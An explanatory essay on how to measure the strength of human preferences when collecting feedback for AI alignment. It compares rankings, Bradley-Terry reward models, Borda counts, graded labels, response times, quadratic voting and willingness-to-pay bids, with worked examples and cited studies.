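Ranking becomes harder as the list grows because people have to place each new option among all the others. A list of 18 values contains 153 pairs. The working paper cites an estimate that ranking values takes three times as long as rating them, and says that ranking demands considerable concentration. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to rank no more than seven options. Some of the InstructGPT rankings included more than that.

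A tired person can shorten the task by favouring options near the top of the list. Shuffling the list for each participant stops the same options from benefiting every time, but it doesn't reveal preferences that the person never worked out.

Researchers can also ask for less than a full ranking. The parents in the survey experiment left the middle seven of the 13 qualities unranked, which spared them the distinctions they probably cared about least. Best–worst scaling breaks a long list into small sets. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* uses a planned missing design instead of rankings. Each person answers only some of the questions and the researcher combines the results, but learns less about each individual.

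### Rankings for AI alignment

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public opinion with the company's written rules for how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values matter. For each prompt, they ranked four replies and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's rules, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that this figure depends on how the language model interpreted the rules, and that participants judged each case in isolation, without weighing one principle against another.

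The choice of replies matters as much as the ranking. OpenAI generated three of the four replies to represent different opinions about the best answer. Without a step like this, all four may express similar values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) tested 21 language models and found that, in 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four replies from a model contained none that leaned towards traditional values or towards survival values, which emphasize security. An AI judge classified the replies and agreed with human labels 80% to 91% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain. When no reply reflects traditional values, someone who holds them can only say which reply they dislike least, and the data will not show that the reply they wanted was missing.

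In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected more rankings to test a scoring system based on criteria that participants had written or rated. In this follow-up, 982 people ranked three replies to each of up to 20 prompts. The researchers split the rankings into pairs and left out ties. Participants preferred the higher-scoring reply in a little over 60% of the remaining pairs. The researchers grouped each participant's pairs when calculating the margin of error, so that three pairs from one ranking did not count as three independent answers.

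They also built one ranking per prompt by averaging each reply's position across participants. The scores matched this ranking on about 75% of pairs. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between participants, so this higher figure shows how well the scores predict the group's order. The lower figure shows how well they predict one person's preferences.

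## Reporting how strong a preference is

Rankings show which reply people prefer for each prompt, but not how much the difference between replies matters. A developer who has collected rankings for a thousand prompts may therefore still not know whether to accept a change that improves a chatbot's replies to some prompts and worsens others.

### Two models and two prompts

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can fill this gap. Their proof uses only two prompts and two models. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question and model 2 writes the better poem. Ana and Ben agree on both points. But Ana cares more about the medical answer, so she prefers model 1 overall, while Ben cares more about the poem and prefers model 2.

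Ana and Ben give identical answers if a researcher asks them to compare the replies one prompt at a time. An algorithm that learns only from those answers must pick the same model for both, so one of them gets the wrong model. Repeating the questions doesn't help, because their answers would still match. So no algorithm that uses only such comparisons can pick the preferred model for every possible set of preferences and models.

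This worst-case result doesn't show how often an algorithm picks the wrong model. If one model gave the better reply to both prompts, knowing which replies were better would be enough to choose it. Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to put replies in the right order. That is true if the system can pick the best reply to each prompt separately, but not if improving one reply makes another worse. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs in a run of direct preference optimization by tracking 100 comparisons kept out of training. The average error fell, but the error on 27% of the comparisons was higher at the end than at the start.

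### Asking about the trade-off itself

The theorem covers only data in which people compare replies to the same prompt, and its conclusion depends heavily on that restriction. "Would you rather have the better medical answer or the better poem?" is also a plain pairwise choice, and one answer would tell Ana and Ben apart. Whitfill and Slocum asked something similar in one of their tests, where people compared replies to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall.

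Comparing replies to different prompts isn't enough by itself. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) showed annotators two prompts with one reply each and asked which reply suited its own prompt better. An annotator could choose a brilliant poem over a mediocre medical answer, yet think that improving the medical answer is far more urgent. The developer needs to know which improvement matters more, because whichever model they choose will have to reply to both prompts.

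The study does suggest that people can compare unlike things. Two annotators agreed on 65.4% of these comparisons on average, against 69.5% when both replies answered the same prompt. (The paper's text gives 68% for the mixed comparisons, but the figures in its table average 65.4%.)

Another way to measure strength with plain choices is the standard gamble, which health economists use to value states of health. The person chooses between a middling option for certain and a gamble between a better and a worse one. In the kidney example, the hospital can give the kidney to A, or send it to a centre where B receives it with probability $p$ and C receives it otherwise. The researcher varies $p$ until the person finds the two equally good. If the person judges gambles by their average utility, then

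$$p=\frac{u_A-u_C}{u_B-u_C}$$

A ranking of the three patients can't reveal this ratio. Someone with utilities of 10 for B, 9 for A and 0 for C is indifferent at 90%, while someone who puts A at 1 is indifferent at 10%. Four well-chosen questions narrow $p$ to a range of about six percentage points.

A gamble has to involve both prompts to get around the theorem, because Ana and Ben could also agree on every gamble between replies to a single prompt. One example is a choice between the better poem for certain and the better medical answer with probability $p$. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, fixing a critical medical error is worth 100 and a small improvement elsewhere is worth 0.2. Someone with these values would give up the small improvement for any chance above one in 500 of fixing the error. Whitfill and Slocum list lottery questions as future work.

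The method's weak point is its assumption about average utility. A person who hates gambling with a patient's life may refuse to send the kidney away unless B is almost certain to get it. The formula then gives A a value close to B's, although the person may think B's claim is much stronger. Trade-offs between grave and trivial matters also require very small probabilities, which are hard to imagine.

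### A mild majority and a strong minority

Order alone also loses information when researchers combine answers from different people. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer option A and 40 people strongly prefer option B, with these utilities on a shared scale from 0 to 1:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40 people | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.66 |

B is much better on average. But if everybody compares the options once and makes no mistakes, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model scores A 0.41 higher than B.

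*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. A chatbot trained on everyone's comparisons learns to leave the grant out, which slightly helps most users but badly harms the few who need the money.

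With more than two options, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled answers ranks options by their Borda count, provided each pair appears equally often. An option's Borda count is its average share of wins against the others. Suppose the survey adds an option C. The 60 people rank the three options A, B, C, and the 40 people rank them B, C, A:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
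|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The 40 people put C between B and A, so their preference for B counts for more. The Borda count is therefore slightly sensitive to the strength of a preference, but only through the number of options ranked between two others, which depends on the options the developer chose for the survey.

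It also rewards dishonesty. If the 60 people pretend to like C better than B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins.

In effect, each person contributes only an option's position in their own ranking, so a reply in last place counts the same whether that person finds it dangerous or slightly dull. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage, because a system that gave full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that the Borda order matches the order of average utilities if people's disagreements are random and follow the same pattern for every option. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition, because people disagree much more about it than about other content.

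Their own remedy is to train a reward model that gives each reply a range of scores instead of one. A wide range is a sign that annotators' answers conflict because of something missing from the data. They tested this on comparisons in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model scored the unsafe reply higher for 25% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies). That share fell to 13% when they used a model with ranges and compared replies by the bottom of each range. The ranges can't show which side of a conflict has more at stake.

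### How mistakes carry information

The 60 people in the example barely prefer A, so in reality some of them would pick B by mistake. Suppose everyone follows a Bradley–Terry model that multiplies each gap in utility by $\beta$, a measure of how reliably people pick the option they prefer:

| $\beta$ | The 60 pick A | The 40 pick B | A's share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 98% | 38% |
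| 10 | 73% | nearly 100% | 44% |
| 20 | 88% | nearly 100% | 53% |
| no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 60% |

When answers are noisy, B wins, as it should. People with weak preferences make more mistakes, so their votes partly cancel out.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how far this helps. They define the distortion of a method as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of what the method picks, in the worst case. Picking A in the example gives a ratio of 0.66 to 0.40, or 1.65. If people never make mistakes, the Borda count's distortion has no upper limit. With Bradley–Terry noise it does, but even with endless data, no method can guarantee a distortion below

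$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

if each person makes only one comparison and there are many options. For $\beta = 5$ this is about 2.5.

Suppose 20% of people give one special option a utility of 1 and the others 0, while the remaining 80% give the special option 0 and the others 0.1. With $\beta = 5$, every option, including the special one, wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The data look as if nobody had any preference, yet the special option has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08.

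RLHF can do much worse than this limit. Developers usually keep the trained model close to its original version, and Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a model that no other permitted model would beat in more than half of comparisons, and its distortion never exceeds the limit above. These results describe worst cases, so they don't show how much average utility real chatbots lose. The analysis also assumes that everyone's utilities share one scale and that everyone is equally reliable, but in practice an erratic person with strong views would look like someone who hardly cares.

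Asking each person the same question several times would reveal the hidden minority. If everyone in the 20/80 example compared the special option with another one ten times, most of the 20% would pick the special option every time, while the 80% would pick it about four times each. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) calculates how many repetitions per person and task are enough to rank options by average utility. This number grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average utility between two options, so each tenfold reduction in the gap adds the same number of repetitions.

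A simple average of each person's estimated utilities can need about a hundred times as many. It cuts off estimates above the largest possible gap, so overestimates no longer balance underestimates. The best of Aiyer and Shao's algorithms draws the number of repetitions at random for each person. In one set of simulations, it needed an average of 1 to 2.24 repetitions per person.

Real datasets rarely contain even that many. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, fewer than three per user. Aiyer and Shao also assume that repeated answers are independent, which is doubtful if people remember what they said.

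### Obvious differences and important ones

Even perfect data on how often people choose an option would not show how important the choice is. Whitfill and Slocum compare two cases. In the first, the two replies are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one reply gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly everyone picks the better reply in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns the same utility gap to both pairs.

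The same thing happened in McElfresh and colleagues' surveys about the two kidney patients who differed by one drink a week. How often people choose an option mainly shows how easily they can tell which is better, and repeating the question doesn't change that. Researchers who want to know how important a difference is have to ask people about it.

### "Slightly better" and "much better"

The easiest way to ask is to add a label to the comparison. NVIDIA's annotators, for example, marked whether the reply they preferred was slightly better, better or much better. A developer then has to turn the label into a number $m$, such as 1 for "slightly" and 3 for "much", and build it into the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If $\Delta r$ is the amount by which the reward model scores the preferred reply above the other, there are three common formulas:

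$$\text{plain: } -\ln\sigma(\Delta r)\qquad \text{margin: } -\ln\sigma(\Delta r-m)\qquad \text{weighted: } -m\ln\sigma(\Delta r)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The margin formula asks for a wider gap in score when the label is stronger. The weighted formula counts a "much better" as three ordinary answers. Wang and colleagues calculated the margin and weighted losses for several cases, including these:

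| The model puts the preferred reply | Label | Plain | Margin | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ahead by 1 | slightly better | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| ahead by 1 | much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| behind by 3 | slightly better | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 |
| behind by 3 | much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

They prefer the weighted version because the margin formula gives a model a high loss of 2.13 even when it has the order right, so training might undo a correct prediction. That objection is a little unfair, since a narrow gap between the scores is a mistake if the annotator said "much better".

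The formulas can also produce different winners. Suppose the 60 people in the earlier example mark A as slightly better and the 40 mark B as much better. The plain formula puts A ahead by 0.41, and the margin formula puts A ahead by 0.40. The margin formula limits how much any one answer can affect the scores, whatever its label. The weighted formula counts 120 answers for B against 60 for A, so it puts B ahead by 0.69.

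That result depends on a number the developer picked. If "much better" counted as 1.4 answers instead of 3, A would win again. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scheme that counts the three labels as 1, 3 and 10. The paper calls these numbers margins, although its formula uses them as weights. An annotator's answer doesn't show whether "much better" means three times or ten times as much as "slightly better".

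A slider avoids fixed labels. The person moves it from the middle towards A or B, and a program looks for utilities whose differences match the positions. Suppose someone puts B 20 points above A and A 40 points above C. Those two answers are enough to estimate that A is two thirds of the way from C to B, while a standard gamble would take several questions to get close. Comparing B with C provides a check, because B should be 60 points above C. But if the slider stops at 50, the person can't report a gap of 60. In the closest fit to all three answers, B is about 17 points above A and A is about 37 above C, so the slider's limit alone has made both gaps too small.

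### Response time

Some researchers try to measure strength without asking about it, by timing the answers. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that response times cost almost nothing to collect and don't disturb the person. The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for A or B builds up unevenly until it reaches a boundary and the person answers. The stronger the preference, the faster the evidence drifts towards one side. In the simplest version of the model, with A coded as +1 and B as −1,

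$$\frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average response time}}\;\propto\; u_A-u_B$$

Suppose a person always picks A over both B and C, taking one second to choose between A and B and three seconds to choose between A and C. The choices are equally one-sided, but the formula makes the gap between A and B three times as large as the gap between A and C. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise finds that response times add the most information when preferences are strong. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same ratio to adapt a reward model to new kinds of people, and proves that this is not always possible from choices alone. It assumes that several annotators share exactly the same preferences.

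People also differ in how fast they read and click. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within one annotator or a similar group. It sorts an annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster answers larger gaps in utility. In simulations, it matched the Bradley–Terry model using 61% to 83% as much data. Shuffling the response times removed this advantage, so the advantage came from the times. But the researchers simulated those times on the assumption that stronger preferences lead to faster answers, so the result is not evidence that real annotators behave that way.

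I trust response times even less for moral questions. People spot a spelling mistake quickly even when it matters little, so a fast answer may reflect an obvious difference rather than an important one. Choice frequencies have the same problem. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, people took longer when they went against their usual choice. This fits the theory that slow answers mean close calls, but people may also take longer because a life is at stake.

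### Graded comparisons of human values

*Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* tests graded comparisons on human values. People compared two features of liberal democracy at a time and reported how strongly they preferred one, instead of rating each feature separately. The rating questions followed the European Social Survey, a large survey of public attitudes, and both formats introduced the questions with the same wording. The comparisons took longer than the ratings but gave more reliable and more valid measurements.

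That is encouraging, but the paper calls the study exploratory, and the study tested graded comparisons against ratings, not against plain pairwise choices. The improvement might therefore come from comparing values in pairs, and reporting the strength might add little. An experiment with all three formats could separate the two effects.

### Comparing one person's "much better" with another's

Strength reports are most useful for comparing a person's own preferences. If Ana says that the medical answer is much better and the poem slightly better, a developer has good reason to fix the medical answer for her. If Ana says "much better" and Ben says "slightly better" about the same pair, Ana may care more, or she may just use stronger words. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten changes none of their choices, even between gambles, so Ana's and Ben's individual choices can't show which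 explanation is right.

Whitfill and Slocum avoid this problem in their theorem by treating the preferences as those of a single developer. For their data, which came from five people, they suggest dividing each person's values by the standard deviation of those values. This gives everyone the same spread while still counting a person's strong preferences for more than their weak ones. But it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. If a survey contained only options A and B, giving everyone the same spread would make all 100 preferences equally strong, and the majority with mild preferences would win again.

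Equal influence is a reasonable principle for a vote, but it suits the Pell Grant badly because some students have more to lose. Choosing which rule to use is a moral decision, and a developer who simply adds up the labels makes that decision without stating it.

Adding up the labels also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better" and people can choose it without penalty, the 60 people who mildly prefer A can all choose it, and A wins by 180 to 120.

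## Bids, budgets and willingness to pay

In economics, a person's willingness to pay (WTP) is the most they would give up to get one option instead of another. People can bid money or points from a fixed budget. Bidding discourages exaggeration more than verbal ratings do, since a person can call every preference "much better" without losing anything. If Ana offers $6 for the better medical answer and $1 for the better poem, and the researcher may actually collect, she can lose money by exaggerating.

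### The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure

Making Ana pay whatever she bids doesn't work, because she then gains by bidding less than the better answer is worth to her. Suppose it is worth $6. The researcher draws a secret price between $0 and $10, and Ana gets the better answer if her bid is at least that high. If she bids $6, she gains nothing, because she pays exactly what the answer is worth to her. She does best by bidding $3, half her true value. That bid wins 30% of the time and leaves her $3 better off when it does.

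In 1964, Gary Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure that separates the bid from the price:

1. Ana states the most she would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one.
2. The researcher draws a price at random.
3. If the price is no higher than her bid, she pays the price and gets the better answer. Otherwise she keeps her money and gets the worse one.

Her bid now decides whether she buys but never how much she pays. Here is what she gains or loses with three different bids:

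| Price drawn | Bid of $4 | Bid of $6 | Bid of $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | +$3 | +$3 | +$3 |
| $5 | 0 | +$1 | +$1 |
| $7 | 0 | 0 | −$1 |
| Average over all prices from $0 to $10 | $1.60 | $1.80 | $1.60 |

If she bids less than $6, she misses some purchases she would have been glad to make, and if she bids more, she sometimes pays more than the answer is worth to her. A bid of $6 does at least as well as any other at every price, so she doesn't need to guess how the researcher draws the price.

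For a true value $v$ and a bid $b$, with all prices from $0 to $10 equally likely, her average gain is

$$\int_0^b \frac{v-p}{10}\,dp=\frac{v^2-(v-b)^2}{20}$$

which is highest when $b=v$. The formula also shows a weakness. Bidding $5 instead of $6 costs Ana only five cents on average, so she has little reason to work out her value precisely.

The procedure also requires a real sale, in which Ana actually pays for the better answer if the price is low enough and gets the worse one if it isn't.

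### A fixed budget of points

The person in the running example bid 15 of their 100 points on patient B. Points are worthless outside the survey, so a bidder gives up only the chance to use them on other decisions.

In cumulative voting, the simplest version, each vote uses one point. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* is one of several works that discuss it alongside newer schemes. People seem to like it. In *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023), a small survey of students, respondents scored cumulative voting at 7.63 out of 10 for how well it let them express their preferences, against 6.06 for ranking, and three quarters preferred cumulative voting. The survey measured how the students felt about the method, so their votes could still have been inaccurate.

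In theory, such votes are a poor measure of how strongly people feel. Suppose a person has 46 points to spend on three decisions, and getting their way is worth 6 to them on the first, 3 on the second and 1 on the third. If an extra vote is equally likely to tip any of the three, a vote on the first decision is always worth twice as much as a vote on the second. The person should put all 46 points on the first, so the researcher can't tell how much the other two matter. *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which linear budgets did narrow people's answers to one or two issues.

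### Why the price of votes is squared

In quadratic voting, each additional vote on the same decision costs more than the last. One vote costs 1 point, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so $v$ votes cost $v^2$ points. With 46 points, the person can now buy 6 votes on the first decision, 3 on the second and 1 on the third, for 36 + 9 + 1 points. This is the best way to spend the points, and the number of votes on each decision matches how much it matters to them.

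To see why, let $w_k$ be how much decision $k$ matters, $v_k$ the number of votes on it, and $q$ the chance that one more vote tips it. At $v_k$ votes, buying slightly more costs $2v_k$ points per vote (the derivative of $v_k^2$) and brings an expected benefit of $q\,w_k$ per vote. If one decision offered more benefit per point than another, the person could gain by moving points to it. So at the best allocation the benefit per point is the same everywhere:

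$$\frac{q\,w_1}{2v_1}=\frac{q\,w_2}{2v_2}=\dots\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad v_k=w_k\sqrt{\frac{B}{\sum_j w_j^2}}$$

Here $B$ is the budget. The square root is the same for every decision, so votes are proportional to strength.

Other prices don't have this property. If $v$ votes cost $v^3$, a decision that matters nine times as much gets only three times the votes, and if they cost $v^{1.5}$, it gets 81 times as many. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, state that the quadratic price is the only one that works. The Big Questions' *Quadratic Voting* (2018), a blog post, adds that the currency doesn't matter, so voters could pay with dollars or with a yearly allowance of, say, 100 credits. A researcher has to count votes instead of credits, because a person who spends 36 credits on one decision and 9 on another buys 6 votes and 3 votes, and so cares twice as much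 about the first, not four times as much.

The derivation assumes that a vote is equally likely to tip every decision. Lalley and Weyl show that even in their own model this holds only approximately, and only for most voters, but the outcome still approaches the best one as the electorate grows. The assumption is harder to defend in surveys, where votes usually decide nothing. If no vote can tip a decision, $q$ is zero and people have no reason under the theory to be honest. The budget may still help by making people compare issues they would otherwise judge one at a time.

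A fixed budget also hides how much a person cares overall. If all of someone's preferences were ten times stronger, they would still cast the same votes. In the example of the 60 people who slightly prefer option A (a gap of 0.1 in utility) and the 40 who strongly prefer B (a gap of 0.8), B would win by 320 votes to 60 if everyone valued money equally and used it to buy one vote for each 0.1 of utility. If each person instead has 100 points and this is the only question, everybody buys ten votes and A wins by 600 to 400. The minority can win only if the survey has other questions on which the majority would rather spend its points.

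### Quadratic voting compared with rating scales

Quarfoot and colleagues asked registered American voters about ten political proposals, including a higher minimum wage and a ban on abortion. One group of 1,095 people used a seven-step Likert scale, the standard survey scale of agreement, from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". Another 1,048 people each had 100 points to use on votes for or against the proposals, and casting n votes on a proposal used n² points.

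| | Likert scale | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent answering | 102 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Changes to answers, per person | 1 | 5 |
| Share of proposals on which a person changed their answer | 8% | 35% |
| Participants' rating of the survey, out of 10 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

The times don't include the 90-second introduction that the voters also watched. The team takes the extra changes as a sign of thought. Some probably did reflect thought, but people also have to change their answers when they run out of points.

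Quadratic voting produced fewer extreme answers, and the team suggests that political divides may partly depend on the survey method. Much of this moderation comes from the limited budget of points. Someone who spreads 100 points evenly over ten proposals can cast only three of a possible ten votes on each, however strongly they feel.

A follow-up question gives better evidence. Participants ticked the issues on which they wanted information about how to take action. People who gave the top Likert answer in favour of a proposal ticked its box 42% of the time. Those who cast at least three votes in favour did so 43% of the time, but the share was lower for exactly three votes and higher for four or more. The votes therefore separated people whom the Likert scale had put in one category. Ticking a box requires no sacrifice, however. The researchers also noticed that surprisingly few people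 cast zero votes on a proposal, and suspect that some used up leftover points on issues they were neutral about, so a single vote may mean very little.

*I can show what I really like* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared survey answers with decisions about money. Online workers were randomly assigned to answer using a Likert scale or quadratic voting. One experiment was about which social causes deserve government spending, and the other was about what matters when watching a video. Each participant then said how much of a possible $35 lottery prize they would donate to each option. Quadratic votes matched the donations better than Likert answers did, with a medium to large effect, as long as people had enough points.

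*In a nutshell* (2022), a summary by the same team at Crowd Dynamics Lab, describes preliminary results from a third experiment. A budget with linear prices did not do significantly better than the Likert scale, and neither did quadratic prices without a budget. The lab concludes that both the budget and quadratic prices are necessary. This conclusion is too strong, because a preliminary experiment can easily miss a real difference. The donation test also suits budget methods, since dividing $35 among several causes is itself a budget task.

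In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) ran a more demanding test with 3,551 American adults and ten political issues. They added a third group that answered on a Likert scale and then said how important each issue was to them personally. Survey designers need this comparison because an extra question is much easier to explain than quadratic prices. Participants could then donate part of a possible $100 prize to one of four groups campaigning on gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them took part again and could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. They could also raise or lower a payment to another participant after learning which causes that person had supported.

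Quadratic votes predicted the donations significantly better than Likert answers did. For the later tasks, the estimated effect of moving from one end of the scale to the other was at least twice as large for quadratic votes as for Likert answers. Adding the importance question raised the Likert estimates by at most half, and none of these improvements was statistically significant. The later tasks had too few participants to show whether quadratic votes did better than Likert answers with the importance question.

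Cavaillé and colleagues' measure may make quadratic voting look better than it is. They rescaled each format's answers to run from 0 to 1. For quadratic voting, the ends of the scale were seven votes for or against, and few people cast that many. If two formats correlate equally well with donations but one format's answers are spread half as widely across the scale, its estimated effect will be twice as large. Comparing how accurately each format predicts an individual's behaviour would avoid this problem.

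The same study found that quadratic votes reveal self-interest. Nearly everyone who answered on the Likert scale strongly supported equal pay for men and women, but people who cast more quadratic votes for it were more likely to be women. This is useful for predicting political action but complicates learning moral judgments, because ten votes may reflect a strong view about fairness or a large personal stake.

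Long lists make the task harder. In 2019, members of the Colorado House used quadratic voting to set priorities among 107 bills. In *Organize, Then Vote*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed a screen where people sort the options into positive, neutral and negative before buying votes. In a laboratory study with 41 people and up to 24 options, those who sorted first spent more time on each option and jumped around the list less. The study measured effort and behaviour, so it doesn't show that their votes were more accurate.

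### Willingness to pay for chatbot replies

Whitfill and Slocum, who proved that order alone can't settle trade-offs between prompts, also collected bids to supply the missing information. They hired five annotators, including undergraduates and experienced freelancers. Each annotator saw two replies to a prompt, put the better one on top and typed the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the other. Sometimes they gave the value as a multiple of a reference improvement instead of in money. The public dataset contains over 25,000 of these judgments. The annotators said informally that giving an amount took 6% to 10% longer than giving only the order.

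The amounts look sensible in the two examples the paper prints. A full answer about data structures got a value of 6.34 when the alternative was just a spreadsheet error message. A more formal explanation of "nuclear family" got 0.13 over a chatty one.

To train on bids, Whitfill and Slocum choose scores $r$ whose differences come as close as possible to the bids:

$$\min_r\sum_i\big(r(y_i')-r(y_i)-w_i\big)^2$$

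Here $w_i$ is the bid for reply $y_i'$ instead of $y_i$. A bid of 5 pulls the two scores five units apart and a bid of 1 pulls them one unit apart, whereas ordinary training would count each as a single win. The team also built this idea into direct preference optimization.

In the test where annotators compared replies to three prompts and then chose between two models, they also gave a bid for each prompt. Suppose model 1 has the better reply to one prompt, worth $6, and model 2 has the better replies to the other two, worth $0.50 each. Training on order alone favours model 2 because it wins on two of the three prompts, while training on bids favours model 1.

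| | Cases | Bids picked the preferred model | Order alone picked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 401 | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| Cases where the two methods disagreed | 48 | 91.7% | 33.3% |

The figures in the bottom row add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct when an annotator liked both models equally. The whole advantage of bids comes from those 48 cases, in which bids were right 44 times and order alone 16 times. With only three prompts, the model that wins on more of them is usually the one people prefer, so order alone does well. A real chatbot has to handle far more prompts, and the result doesn't show whether the advantage would then grow or shrink.

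Two features of the test may have inflated the advantage. The same person gave the bids and the overall verdict, so an annotator who had just typed 6, 0.50 and 0.50 could add them up to reach the verdict. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results.

When the team trained a chatbot on the dataset, the gains were smaller. On new pairs, the version trained on bids picked the preferred reply 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the version trained on order. The gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8% when pairs with higher bids counted for more, as one would hope if bids direct training towards important differences. On matters of style, the version trained on bids did worse, at 55.6% against 66.7%. In Arena-Hard, a test in which an AI judge compares replies with those of GPT-4, it won 5.9% of comparisons and the version trained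 on order won 3.8%. The results depended heavily on how closely training kept the chatbot to its original version. At the loosest setting, the version trained on bids scored 65% on new pairs and the version trained on order scored 50%, while at the strictest both scored 34%.

In a simulation, the advantage was larger. Another AI model supplied exact values for the replies, and training on these values for 2,000 steps gave better results than training on only the order of the replies for over 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that bids would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many bids as rankings. This conclusion is premature because human bids contain errors that the simulated ones did not.

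### What a dollar measures

The annotators in this study never paid for a better reply, so the guarantee of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure doesn't apply to their bids.

The theory also assumes that utility is linear in money, meaning that each further dollar matters as much to a person as the last one. Only then does a bid of $10 stand for exactly twice the improvement of a bid of $5. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) cites a laboratory experiment that gives this kind of utility some support. It is plausible for small sums but not for large ones. Suppose two people's satisfaction with money grows with the logarithm of their savings, and both would gain equally from two improvements, one ten times as important as the other:

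| Savings | Highest bid for the lesser improvement | Highest bid for the greater one |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $95 | $632 |
| $10,000 | $952 | $6,321 |

Each person's second bid is only 6.6 times the first, because paying it would use up most of their savings. If the improvements were a hundred times less important, the poorer person would bid about $1.00 and $9.95, which is almost the correct ratio. So the assumption causes much larger errors in questions about somebody's life than in questions about a chatbot's wording, where the errors are small.

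The richer person also bids ten times as much for the same improvement, so if a developer added up the bids, that person's values would count ten times as much. The usual solution is to give everyone an equal budget of artificial points, and Quarfoot and colleagues used points partly for this reason. Equal budgets remove the effect of wealth, but the value of a point then depends on the list of questions. Take the person who bought 6, 3 and 1 votes with 46 points. If the survey adds a fourth decision that matters to them as much as the first, they can buy about 4.5 votes on each of those two, 2.2 on the second and 0.7 on the third. Their views and the ratios between their original three votes haven't changed, but their support for the first decision now counts for a quarter less in the total because the survey's writer added a question.

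### When nobody has to pay

People tend to name higher amounts when they know they won't have to pay, which is called hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum defend their use of stated bids by citing a 2005 review by Murphy and colleagues, which they read as showing that stated and real bids are not very different. In that review, the median ratio of stated to real amounts was about 1.35, although some stated amounts were many times the real ones.

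If everybody overstated every bid by 35%, it wouldn't matter, because the ratios between bids would stay the same, but exaggerating more on some subjects than on others would distort them. For example, an annotator might bid honestly for improving a recipe but name too large a sum for removing a racist remark, because that seems the decent answer. The chatbot's training would then give removing the remark more weight than the annotator does. An average across studies can't show how often this happens, and real payments would be the best check.

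### Values that people won't price

Some people refuse to put a price on a life. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a choice between money and something people hold sacred a taboo trade-off. In an experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a large sum on saving a child or on the hospital's other needs. They thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the child. When he had to choose between two children, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off, they thought better of him if he took a long time. To answer a survey question such as "How many dollars is it worth to you that patient B gets the kidney?", people have to weigh a patient's life against money, as these participants condemned the administrator for doing.

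In contingent valuation, economists ask people what they would pay for something without a market price, such as a clean river. Some people answer zero or refuse to answer because they reject the question, perhaps because they think the polluter should pay. Economists call these protest answers and often exclude them, which limits the results to people who are willing to set a price. But keeping the zeros makes a person with a strong commitment look indifferent.

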